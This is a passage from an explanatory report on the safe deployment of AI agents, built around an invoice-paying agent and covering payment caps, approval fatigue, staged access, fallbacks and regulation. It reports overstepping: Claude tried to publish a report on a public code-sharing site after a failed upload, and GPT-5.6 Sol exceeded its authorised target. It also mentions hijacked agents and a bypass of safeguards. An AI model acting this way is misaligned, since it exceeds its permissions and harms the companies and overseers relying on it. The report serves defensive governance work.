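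Restricting the network means listing the few places the agent may connect to, such as the accounting system, the mailbox and the model's provider, and blocking the rest. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, after an upload to a company drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic's automated check stopped it, but a network that blocked the site would have stopped it too. However, an approved connection can still carry the wrong data. A hijacked agent with email access can send the price list to a criminal, and a firewall will treat the message as ordinary mail.

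Caps on spending and speed belong in the payment system, where the agent can't change them, because a sentence in its instructions doesn't enforce a limit. The company also needs a limit per supplier, because an agent can get around a limit on single payments by paying a £2,000 invoice in four parts of £500. Caps also work for emails sent to new addresses or customer records opened in an hour. They work less well for protecting secrets, since one message can hold the whole customer list. Someone can also hold up payments to real suppliers by sending enough junk invoices to use up the cap.

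Logs are useful only if the agent can't alter them and somebody reads them. The joint guide recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has approved it. The agent can't alter the bank's own record of payments, but making sure somebody reads it is harder. Suppose the bank alerts the finance manager whenever the agent pays an account for the first time, and this cuts detection time from three hours to ten minutes. The loss falls from £60,000 to about £3,300 even without a cap, provided the manager sees the alert promptly.

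Someone then has to stop the agent. If it makes 40 payments an hour of £500 each, every minute of delay costs about £333. Closing the program may leave payments waiting at the bank and the agent's keys still working, so whoever stops it also has to cancel those payments and revoke the keys. The company can then return the model, instructions and memory to the last version that worked, if it kept that version, and restore any records the agent changed. Rolling back won't recover money that has left the account.

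Many companies will write this procedure down and never try it. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies write that "it is not enough to have controls" and that executives must be confident the controls will work in a real incident. The finance manager could pick an ordinary morning, ask for the agent to be stopped, and time how long it takes. The test could reveal, before a real incident, that the only person with the right password is on holiday.

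### Why reviewers start to approve without reading

Human approval can stop an agent from doing anything irreversible until a person agrees, but it only works if that person checks the requests. Suppose the agent takes ten steps for each of 40 invoices, including lookups and draft emails, and the company asks the clerk to approve every step. At 30 seconds each, the 400 approvals would take three hours and 20 minutes. The clerk has other work and nearly all the requests are fine, so the clerk may spend one second clicking "approve" instead of checking each request.

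The best evidence I know of on what happens next comes from Anthropic. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests, which proves little by itself because most requests are probably harmless. So Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, gave them a coding task, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. A clerk with 400 approvals a day would pass the fiftieth request within the first hour.

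The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a clerk handling an employer's money. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. But both groups worked in the same artificial setting, so the setting doesn't easily explain the drop.

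Users outside the experiment often stop reviewing altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approvals switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, for instance by showing a short command that ran a long script. A clerk who sees "Run payment tool?" also has too little information to judge the request.

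Reviewers also tend to trust work that looks finished. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that people overseeing agents often decided whether to check further based on whether the output appeared to work. A draft payment with the right supplier name and total appears to work, even if the account number belongs to a thief. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review older research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. They argue that long use of such systems also weakens the skills a reviewer needs.

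The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models reviewers rather than observing real ones, compares a system that asks five times a day with one that asks 500 times. An attacker can hide a bad request much more easily among 500. The invoice clerk doesn't need to approve lookups, because a lookup changes nothing and the agent's permissions already limit what it can open. If only payments need approval, 400 requests become 40, and if only unusual payments do, perhaps five. The company should choose which actions need approval, because an agent that makes that choice itself can decide not to ask.

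Some ways of reducing an agent's permission requests also remove the protection they provide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that an "always allow" button quietly widens what the user trusts. Letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox is better, and by Anthropic's figures it cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%, but the protection depends on the sandbox being set up correctly.

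The wording of a request matters too. "Pay £480 to Harlow Paper, into an account first used today" gives the clerk a reason to stop. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) presents an approval screen that links a request to the agent's earlier steps and shows their combined consequence, which would help when individually harmless permissions add up to harm. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, against 3% of single permission requests. People do seem to read plans, though some of those rejections are surely about taste more than safety.

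Anthropic's automated filter blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, however long the session had lasted. It missed 116, and the human testers caught only six of those, so using both would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding a tired reviewer to a good filter therefore helps very little, at least for commands like these. But even after Anthropic strengthened the filter with help from Apollo Research, it missed 7% of a set of deliberately difficult attacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

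*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce more than people can review, and warns that this can go unnoticed long before any failure gets through. A company can check for it by borrowing Anthropic's method and planting a false invoice now and then. If the clerk releases it, the company learns that its approval step doesn't work and only has to cancel one payment. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue.

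### From reading to paying

Staged deployment widens an agent's access in steps, each of which depends on evidence from the one before. For the invoice agent, the steps might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent can do | What the clerk does | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Open invoices and orders, and list problems | Pays every invoice as before | Disclosure of whatever it can read |
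| Drafts | Prepare payments to suppliers already on file | Checks and releases each payment | Any wrong payment the clerk releases |
| Small payments | Pay up to £500 when the invoice matches an order | Handles larger and unusual invoices | £5,000 a day until somebody notices |

In the first stage, the clerk should decide about each invoice before looking at the agent's list. Mitchell and colleagues describe anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. If the clerk looks at the list first, this bias will lead the company to overestimate the agent's accuracy.

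The second stage should last long enough to include the end of a month, when odd invoices tend to arrive. The agent still can't change bank details. If a supplier appears to have a new account, the clerk phones the number already on file, because the number on the invoice may belong to a fraudster. When the stage ends, the company compares the results with the pass marks it set before the trial.

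A low rate of corrections could mean that the agent prepares payments well, or that the clerk has stopped reading them. The records look the same in both cases, so a company may give the agent more access just when the clerk has stopped checking its work. The planted invoices also help tell the two cases apart. If the clerk catches most of them, a low correction rate is decent evidence that the agent prepares payments well.

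In the third stage, the company could start with a lower cap, such as £1,000 a day, and have the bank send the agent's payments in one batch at four o'clock. That gives people most of the day to cancel a bad one. If nobody can explain a payment, the company should move the agent back to drafts immediately. The joint guide recommends rules that restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it does something unexpected, so that nobody has to persuade the sales department first.

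A new model should also start with drafts, even if the old one had been paying invoices for a year, because that access was based on the old model's record. If the drafts stage takes a month and the company switches to each new leading model, about every seven weeks, the agent will make payments on its own for less than three weeks in every seven. A company that wants the agent to work independently will therefore do better with fewer upgrades.

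Many companies may reasonably decide to keep the model at the drafting stage. In this example, the model already does most of the typing after the first two steps, and the last step saves the company only £20 a day.

### What a company gains by waiting

A company that adopts a model a month or two after release can benefit from other people's discoveries. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Three days later, the US government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company then trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Customers who started in July got this filter without doing anything.

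Anthropic says that the bypass was minor and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The example is therefore better evidence of how quickly outsiders find faults than of how much danger early customers faced. Independent test results also accumulate after release, as AISI's did for GPT-6 Astra.

Waiting mostly reveals faults that other people have a reason to look for and publish. Researchers will try to jailbreak a famous new model within hours of its release, but nobody outside a company will find out how the model reads that company's supplier invoices, and other companies seldom disclose their own assistants' payment errors. After the first month or two, a company will probably learn more from a read-only trial than from further waiting. It can also run the trial during the wait, using invoices with the sensitive details replaced.

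The case for waiting is strongest for agents that take irreversible actions or read messages from strangers, since a fault in the model could cost the company money before anyone has published a description of the fault. It is also strong where the current arrangement works well enough, for example in paying suppliers, who don't care which model pays them.

### What waiting costs

Attackers won't wait for a company to finish its trial. The leaders of the Five Eyes agencies write that adversaries already use AI to move faster and that "defenders must do the same". Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, quotes Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's NCSC, making a similar argument at a conference in June. Chichester advised against waiting for certainty, "because it's never coming", and said the British government was using frontier models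 to find vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

Australia's government gave its own agencies more cautious advice. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that a Department of Home Affairs advisory told them they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected and should first apply existing measures, such as patching. I don't think the two positions conflict much.

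A model that finds 200 flaws is useful to an agency that patches promptly, but of little use to one that takes six months to fix the flaws it already knows about.

The argument about attackers supports early adoption mainly for searching the organisation's own software for flaws. The newest model may find flaws that older ones miss, and it needs very little access to do so. A security team can give it a copy of the source code with the passwords removed, block every connection except the one to the provider, and have engineers check and make the repairs. The main remaining risk is that the provider holds the code, which the contract should cover. The argument doesn't justify rushing to let an agent pay invoices, because paying them is no more urgent when attackers have better tools.

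Older models have faults too, as GPT-5.6 Sol's record of exceeding its authorised target shows. Developers also withdraw old models eventually, so a company that puts off every upgrade may have to make one in a hurry. These are reasons to upgrade an agent that is already running, with the same permissions or fewer, once the new model has passed the company's own tests, but not to give the agent new tasks.

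The last drawback of waiting is that employees may start using AI tools their employer hasn't approved, a practice known as shadow AI. The NCSC published a briefing on it on 7 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agency warned that shadow AI will probably persist because staff take up new services faster than organisations can assess them. An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a personal account sends it to a service the company has no contract with and no logs from. If the tool is an agent, an attacker who exploits a flaw in it gains whatever access the employee gave it.

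The briefing cites a finding that 71% of British employees had used unapproved AI tools. The figure comes from Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, which reports a survey of 2,003 employees the company commissioned in October 2025. Microsoft sells workplace AI tools, and the same announcement recommends such tools as the solution. The 71% includes anyone who had ever used an unapproved consumer tool at work. Fewer did so every week, though 51% is still a lot, and 22% had used one for finance-related tasks.

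A ban would be hard to enforce. The NCSC's Chismon said that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools" and should talk openly with staff about the tools they want. Employees will keep adopting new services where security policies can't meet business needs, the agency says in passages quoted by ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know*. The NCSC's older guidance, *Shadow IT*, attributes the use of unapproved technology in general mostly to staff struggling with the tools they have been given.

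The survey suggests that an approved tool would help but wouldn't end the practice. 28% of employees said their company offered no approved option, while 41% said they used the tools they were accustomed to at home. This favours giving staff an approved assistant for drafting and summarising fairly soon. The assistant doesn't need the newest model or a connection to the customer database. A company that refuses all AI until it has finished evaluating an invoice agent is treating two decisions as one, and the decision about drafting is much easier.

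### When the model disappears

Customers who adopted Claude Fable 5 in its first three days also lost access to it. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

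It was 10.21 on a Friday night in London, so the owner of an invoice agent built on Fable 5 would not have found out until Monday that it had stopped working. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own products the next day. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Direct customers still lost the model for 12 working days, in which an agent that paid 40 invoices a day would have left 480 unpaid.

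No test of the model's behaviour would have predicted the suspension, and the customers had done nothing wrong. Their only protection was having another model to fall back on. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that its other models were unaffected, so a company that had kept its agent working with Claude Opus 4.8 could have switched back to it over the weekend.

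If the harness switches to a fallback model by sending it the same requests, that model inherits permission to make payments, possibly without anyone having tested it for that job. People are most tempted to skip that test in an emergency, so it is safer to decide beforehand that any fallback starts with permission only to prepare drafts. The clerk would have more work for a fortnight, but suppliers would still be paid. It is also safer to run the fallback on the company's regular test cases every few months, so that it can quickly be given more access.

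The model that returned in July also behaved differently. Anthropic's new filter flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A software team that resumed work without retesting was therefore using a slightly different system from the one it approved in June, and a different model handled some of its requests.

An older model from the same developer wouldn't help if the developer had an outage, went out of business or lost the right to serve a country. A second developer covers those cases, though two American companies are subject to the same government. iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says* reports official advice that Australian boards treat foreign ownership, control and influence over their AI providers as a cyber risk. The advice came less than two months after the June order but doesn't mention it. An open-weight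 model on the company's own computers would keep working through such an order, but it would need more maintenance and usually be less capable.

Each extra fallback needs its own tests, contract and security review, so most organisations should have one good fallback before they consider a second. According to Digital Watch's *Australia's ASD outlines AI opportunities and risks in cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate suggests including fallback arrangements among the criteria for judging AI and security vendors. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need a way to check the nationality of their AI tools' users. With such a check, a future order of this kind might cut off only some of a company's staff.

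For a company with 40 invoices a day, the cheapest fallback is to have the clerk process them by hand. But Mitchell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system automates, the less prepared its human operator is to take over when it fails. A clerk who hasn't processed an invoice for a year may no longer remember which supplier always gets the VAT wrong. Doing the invoices by hand one day a month would preserve that knowledge and cost less than a contract with a second developer.

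## What should guidance on safe deployment contain?

A company can test a model, cap its access and arrange a fallback, but an urgent upgrade or a new manager can easily undo these precautions. Written guidance makes them more likely to last. It should specify which uses the company allows, what evidence it needs from the supplier, how much testing it does itself, what access each use gets, when to repeat the tests, when to stop an agent, who hears about incidents, and who makes these decisions.

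### What the risks require

Suppose a company has a drafting assistant for all its staff, an email assistant that can change customer records, and an agent that pays invoices. A single rule for all three would be too strict for drafting or too lax for payments, so the company needs tiers of use, each with its own rules.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a fairly detailed way to set them. It separates factors that make a failure worse, such as irreversible actions or access to sensitive data, from factors that make one more likely. The second group includes greater autonomy, exposure to outside text, and a supplier that reveals little about its agent.

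In one of IMDA's case studies, for example, the automation company Dayos scored each type of IT support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the lowest-risk 60% of tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

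Dayos sells the platform its agent runs on, so it has an interest in showing that the arrangement works. Its lowest tier includes password resets, which it counts as fully reversible. But an impostor could ask for a reset and then confirm the agent's proposal. The company could reset the password again, but it couldn't take back what the impostor had read in the meantime. Dayos may check identities separately, but a company should still choose the tier by the worst thing a request could lead to, even if the action itself is easy to undo.

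Guidance should require both evidence from the developer and tests by the company deploying the model. The company doesn't know how the model behaved in training, and the developer doesn't know which tools and permissions the company's agent will have.

An agent can also move beyond the tier the company approved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier ones by itself. Employees can cause the same problem, for instance by adding a refund tool to the email assistant because customers keep asking for refunds. The guidance should require companies to reconsider their approval whenever an agent gets a new tool.

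Guidance should call for testing and risk assessment after any change to the model. In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association suspended its chatbot, Tessa, after a move to generative AI led it to give harmful dieting advice. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) attributes the failure to insufficient testing and risk assessment after the update.

Before an agent starts work, a company should also write down its conditions for stopping it, because later somebody will depend on the agent and argue for keeping it running. The company should name the people who receive reports and make decisions, so that a warning doesn't sit unread in a general inbox, as OpenAI's notice of the Medicare intrusion did.

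### How existing guidance compares

Guidance can offer a principle ("give agents little access"), a procedure ("list the agent's permissions and remove those it doesn't use") or a threshold ("no payment above £500 without approval"). The table gives one recommendation for each element and labels it by type. Each label describes only that recommendation, because a document may be more detailed elsewhere. The column for Australian boards covers only the main points that iTnews and the publishers report.

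| Element | Joint guide | Singapore (IMDA) | Ireland (NCSC-IE) | Australian boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and tiers | Principle: low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | Procedure: assess each use against listed risk factors | Procedure: compare the organisation's assets with listed threats | – |
| Supplier's evidence | Procedure: verify components and keep a register of trusted ones | Principle: consider how far a supplier limits visibility and control | Principle: consider security when buying tools | Principle: treat foreign control of suppliers as a cyber risk |
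| Local testing | Procedure: attack the agent in a sandbox before production | Principle: test accuracy, tool use and compliance with policy | Principle: resolve known risks before deployment | – |
| Access | Principle: widen it in phases | Principle: limit tools and systems at the planning stage | Principle: avoid permissions the system doesn't need | Principle: minimum access for agents |
| Re-evaluation | Principle: evaluate continuously | Principle: manage changes, because small ones can have large effects | Principle: reassess when models change | – |
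| Stopping | Procedure: restrict permissions automatically after unexpected behaviour | Principle: reassess the risks after an anomaly | – | – |
| Incidents | Principle: develop and test a response plan | Principle: log the agent's actions | Principle: include AI in existing response plans | – |
| Who decides | Principle: define who owns the risk | Principle: allocate responsibility inside and outside the organisation | Principle: define roles before integration | Principle: directors question management |

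None of these recommendations sets a numerical limit. IMDA comes close when it suggests monitoring how often human reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. These measures address automation bias, which Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) mentions among the subjects of the May update. A company could turn these measures into a threshold, for example by treating payments as unreviewed if the reviewer spends less than five seconds on each.

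The board guidance by ASD (2026) and the Australian Institute of Company Directors contains what AICD (2026) calls "threshold questions", which are apparently starting questions for directors rather than limits. *ASD issues boards with frontier AI cybersecurity guidance* (Gliddon, 2026) lists the guidance's immediate priorities as securing exposed systems and reducing software vulnerabilities. The guidance is therefore mostly about attackers, and a board that followed it could still know little about its own AI agents.

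The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, would add little to the table because it offers general principles for most of these elements and leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance. NCSC-IE recommends the framework as a resource alongside its own assessment.

Some public bodies want more definite advice. NCSC-IE invited 77 people to answer a survey and received 12 responses, from eight government departments and four agencies. Respondents said useful help would include a checklist of "must have" security controls and a list of approved tools. Twelve responses are too few to show how common this view is. But half of the respondents said they lacked access to staff with the right skills, even though they work for central government, so smaller organisations probably find general principles at least as hard to apply.

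### What suppliers must disclose

Most disclosure laws cover what developers must tell governments. Customers can benefit indirectly, but they usually have to obtain the information they need by contract.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation on a model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build AI systems on it. A company that builds its own email assistant is probably entitled to this documentation, but one that buys a finished assistant would have to ask the vendor for it.

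The same Act creates duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, such as systems that screen job applicants. These organisations must follow the supplier's instructions, keep logs, report serious incidents and have competent people oversee the system. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest, and they probably wouldn't cover an ordinary email assistant. Data protection law already applies. NCSC-IE also points to NIS2, an EU directive that requires organisations in critical sectors to manage cyber risks and report incidents. Ireland had not yet written the directive into national law when the agency published its assessment.

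California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. Both states define incidents mainly by the risk of severe harm, so an intrusion as mild as the Medicare one might not count. OpenAI told the Australian government about that intrusion 30 days after finding it, which is twice California's limit and ten times New York's.

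On 10 November 2026, Australia's government proposed six duties for frontier AI companies, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out. The companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents to the government quickly, publish their safety and security frameworks, and respond to updated rules. According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, a new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties.

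The government hasn't defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a reportable incident, and it hasn't said what "rapidly" means or when the duties would start. Piper Alderman says the proposals are not directed at organisations that only use AI.

On the same day, the government released and accepted all 18 recommendations of its Rapid Review of the Medicare case. One is to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. Accepting that recommendation doesn't create a duty to report. Officials will also consider a new criminal offence. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ* reports that it could apply to a developer whose model did harm and who had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

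The review also recommends exploring protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. A developer that expects to be penalised for anything it reports has a reason to investigate slowly, but unconditional protection would weaken the incentive to test carefully. Protecting only prompt reports seems a sensible compromise. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that companies which report in time can expect some protection, although the length of the reporting period is unclear.

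Britain's plans are less definite. Tech.eu reports that the government is working with the NCSC and the AI Security Institute on how to respond to incidents involving agents.

| Law or proposal | Status | Owed to governments | Owed to customers or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Technical documentation on request | Documentation for companies that build on the model |
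| EU AI Act, users of high-risk systems | Delayed to December 2027 or later | Reports of serious incidents | Notice to people affected by certain decisions |
| California | In force | Incident reports within 15 days | Published safety framework |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | Published safety framework |
| Australia | Proposal | Rapid incident reports; access for independent evaluation | Published safety and security framework |

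If a developer's model breaks into somebody's server, the developer may have to tell a government, but none of the incident-reporting rules in the table clearly requires the developer to tell a company that runs the same model on its customer database. That company should ask for a contract that requires the supplier to notify it of such incidents and of changes to the model or its fallback. The contract should also specify which safeguards and monitoring cover the interface the company uses.

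A company with 200 employees can seldom change a large developer's terms. But if the developer leaves a question unanswered, the company can treat that as a lack of evidence and keep the agent in a lower tier.

### A one-page model

The page below is for the 200-person company, whose email assistant handles 2,000 messages a week. All the numbers are illustrative, and another organisation should replace them with its own.

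| Tier | Permitted work | Tests before use | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts and summaries that an employee checks | 50 past cases, no severe failure | Can't send messages or open the customer database |
| 2 | Replies to the customer who wrote, and changes the company can undo before they do harm | 300 random cases with at most three minor failures and no severe ones; 30 hostile messages, none successful | That customer's record only; 50 changes a day |
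| 3 | Payments and other actions the company can't undo | Tier 2 tests, plus a month in which a person released every action | £500 a payment and £5,000 a day, enforced by the bank |
| Prohibited | Changes to permissions, security settings or bank details | – | None |

1. The operations director assigns each use to a tier and signs the decision. If the director asked for the agent, the finance director signs instead.
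2. The supplier states in writing which model and fallback it provides, which safeguards apply, and how it reports changes and incidents. Without these answers, the agent stays in tier 1.
3. Software enforces every limit. An instruction to the model doesn't count as a limit.
4. A new model starts in tier 1. The team repeats the tests after any change to the model, tools, memory or permissions, and otherwise every three months.
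5. Any employee may stop an agent. They must stop it if it contacts an unapproved address, if its logs are missing, if nobody can explain an action, or if staff correct ten of its errors in a day. Only the person who signed the decision may restart it.
6. Employees report incidents to the security lead within an hour. The security lead preserves the logs, tells the supplier within a day, and checks whether the company must notify a regulator or its customers.
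7. When an agent retires, the security lead revokes its keys and deletes any memory the company has no duty to keep.
8. This page expires after six months unless the operations director renews it.

The limit of ten corrections is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. At 400 emails a day, an assistant with a 1% failure rate makes about four errors a day. If errors occur independently, it will make ten or more on about 0.8% of days, so the rule would cause roughly two false alarms a year. If the failure rate rose to 3%, the assistant would make ten or more errors on about 76% of days. The company would usually notice the change within a day or two, but only if staff find and record most of the errors.

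The seventh rule comes from NCSC-IE, which lists retirement as a phase of an AI system's life and warns that logs and outputs can leak if nobody deletes them. A thief could also use an old invoice agent whose keys still work, and employees are unlikely to be watching it.

### Objections to the model

Guidance on AI goes out of date quickly. Singapore launched its governance framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and published a new version 118 days later, after feedback from more than 60 companies. At the median pace since early 2024, a different AI model would have taken the lead twice in that time.

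But IMDA's changes were mostly additions, such as new risk factors, practices and case studies, so a company that had followed the January version would have needed to extend its rules more than replace them. The model page should also go out of date slowly, because it names no particular model and requires new tests when the model changes. The test cases, especially the hostile messages, will go out of date faster because attackers will find new methods. The expiry date prompts somebody to review them, though a busy director could renew the page without reading it.

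The burden on small organisations is a more serious objection. ASD's *Cyber security priorities for boards of directors 2025-26* (2025) says that smaller organisations may not be able to follow all of its advice. A tier 2 test takes about 23 hours if setup takes an eight-hour day and someone spends three minutes reading each of 300 results. Repeating the test every three months takes 92 hours a year, even if the company never changes the model.

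The full procedure takes little time compared with what it saves the company with 2,000 emails a week. If checking each draft takes a minute, letting the assistant reply by itself saves that company more than 1,700 hours a year. A company with five employees and 100 emails a week would save only about 87 hours, less than the testing would take. Letting the assistant act alone without the full procedure would be too risky, so the smaller company should stay in tier 1. There it needs only to run the one-day evaluation described earlier and read drafts before they go out.

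Numerical thresholds can also create false confidence. A manager who hears that the assistant "passed" may not realise that an assistant with a true failure rate of 1%, or 20 errors a week, passes the 300-case test about 65% of the time. Each repeat of the test gives it another chance to pass.

The threshold is still useful for rejecting bad models. An assistant that fails on 3% of emails would pass only about 2% of the time. Without a threshold, the decision would depend on how much the person in charge wanted the assistant, and two managers could disagree about whether the same nine failures were acceptable. To limit false confidence, the signed decision should give the expected number of errors a week instead of the word "passed", and record how many times the team ran the test.

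The model page relies on software limits to contain severe failures, which may be too rare to show up in a test. CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, argued in October that safeguards and human oversight should become stronger as the possible impact of an action grows. The page applies that principle by capping payments at £5,000 a day, however well the agent did in its tests. A company that raises the cap after a good test result is relying on the test to measure the risk of rare failures, which it can't do.
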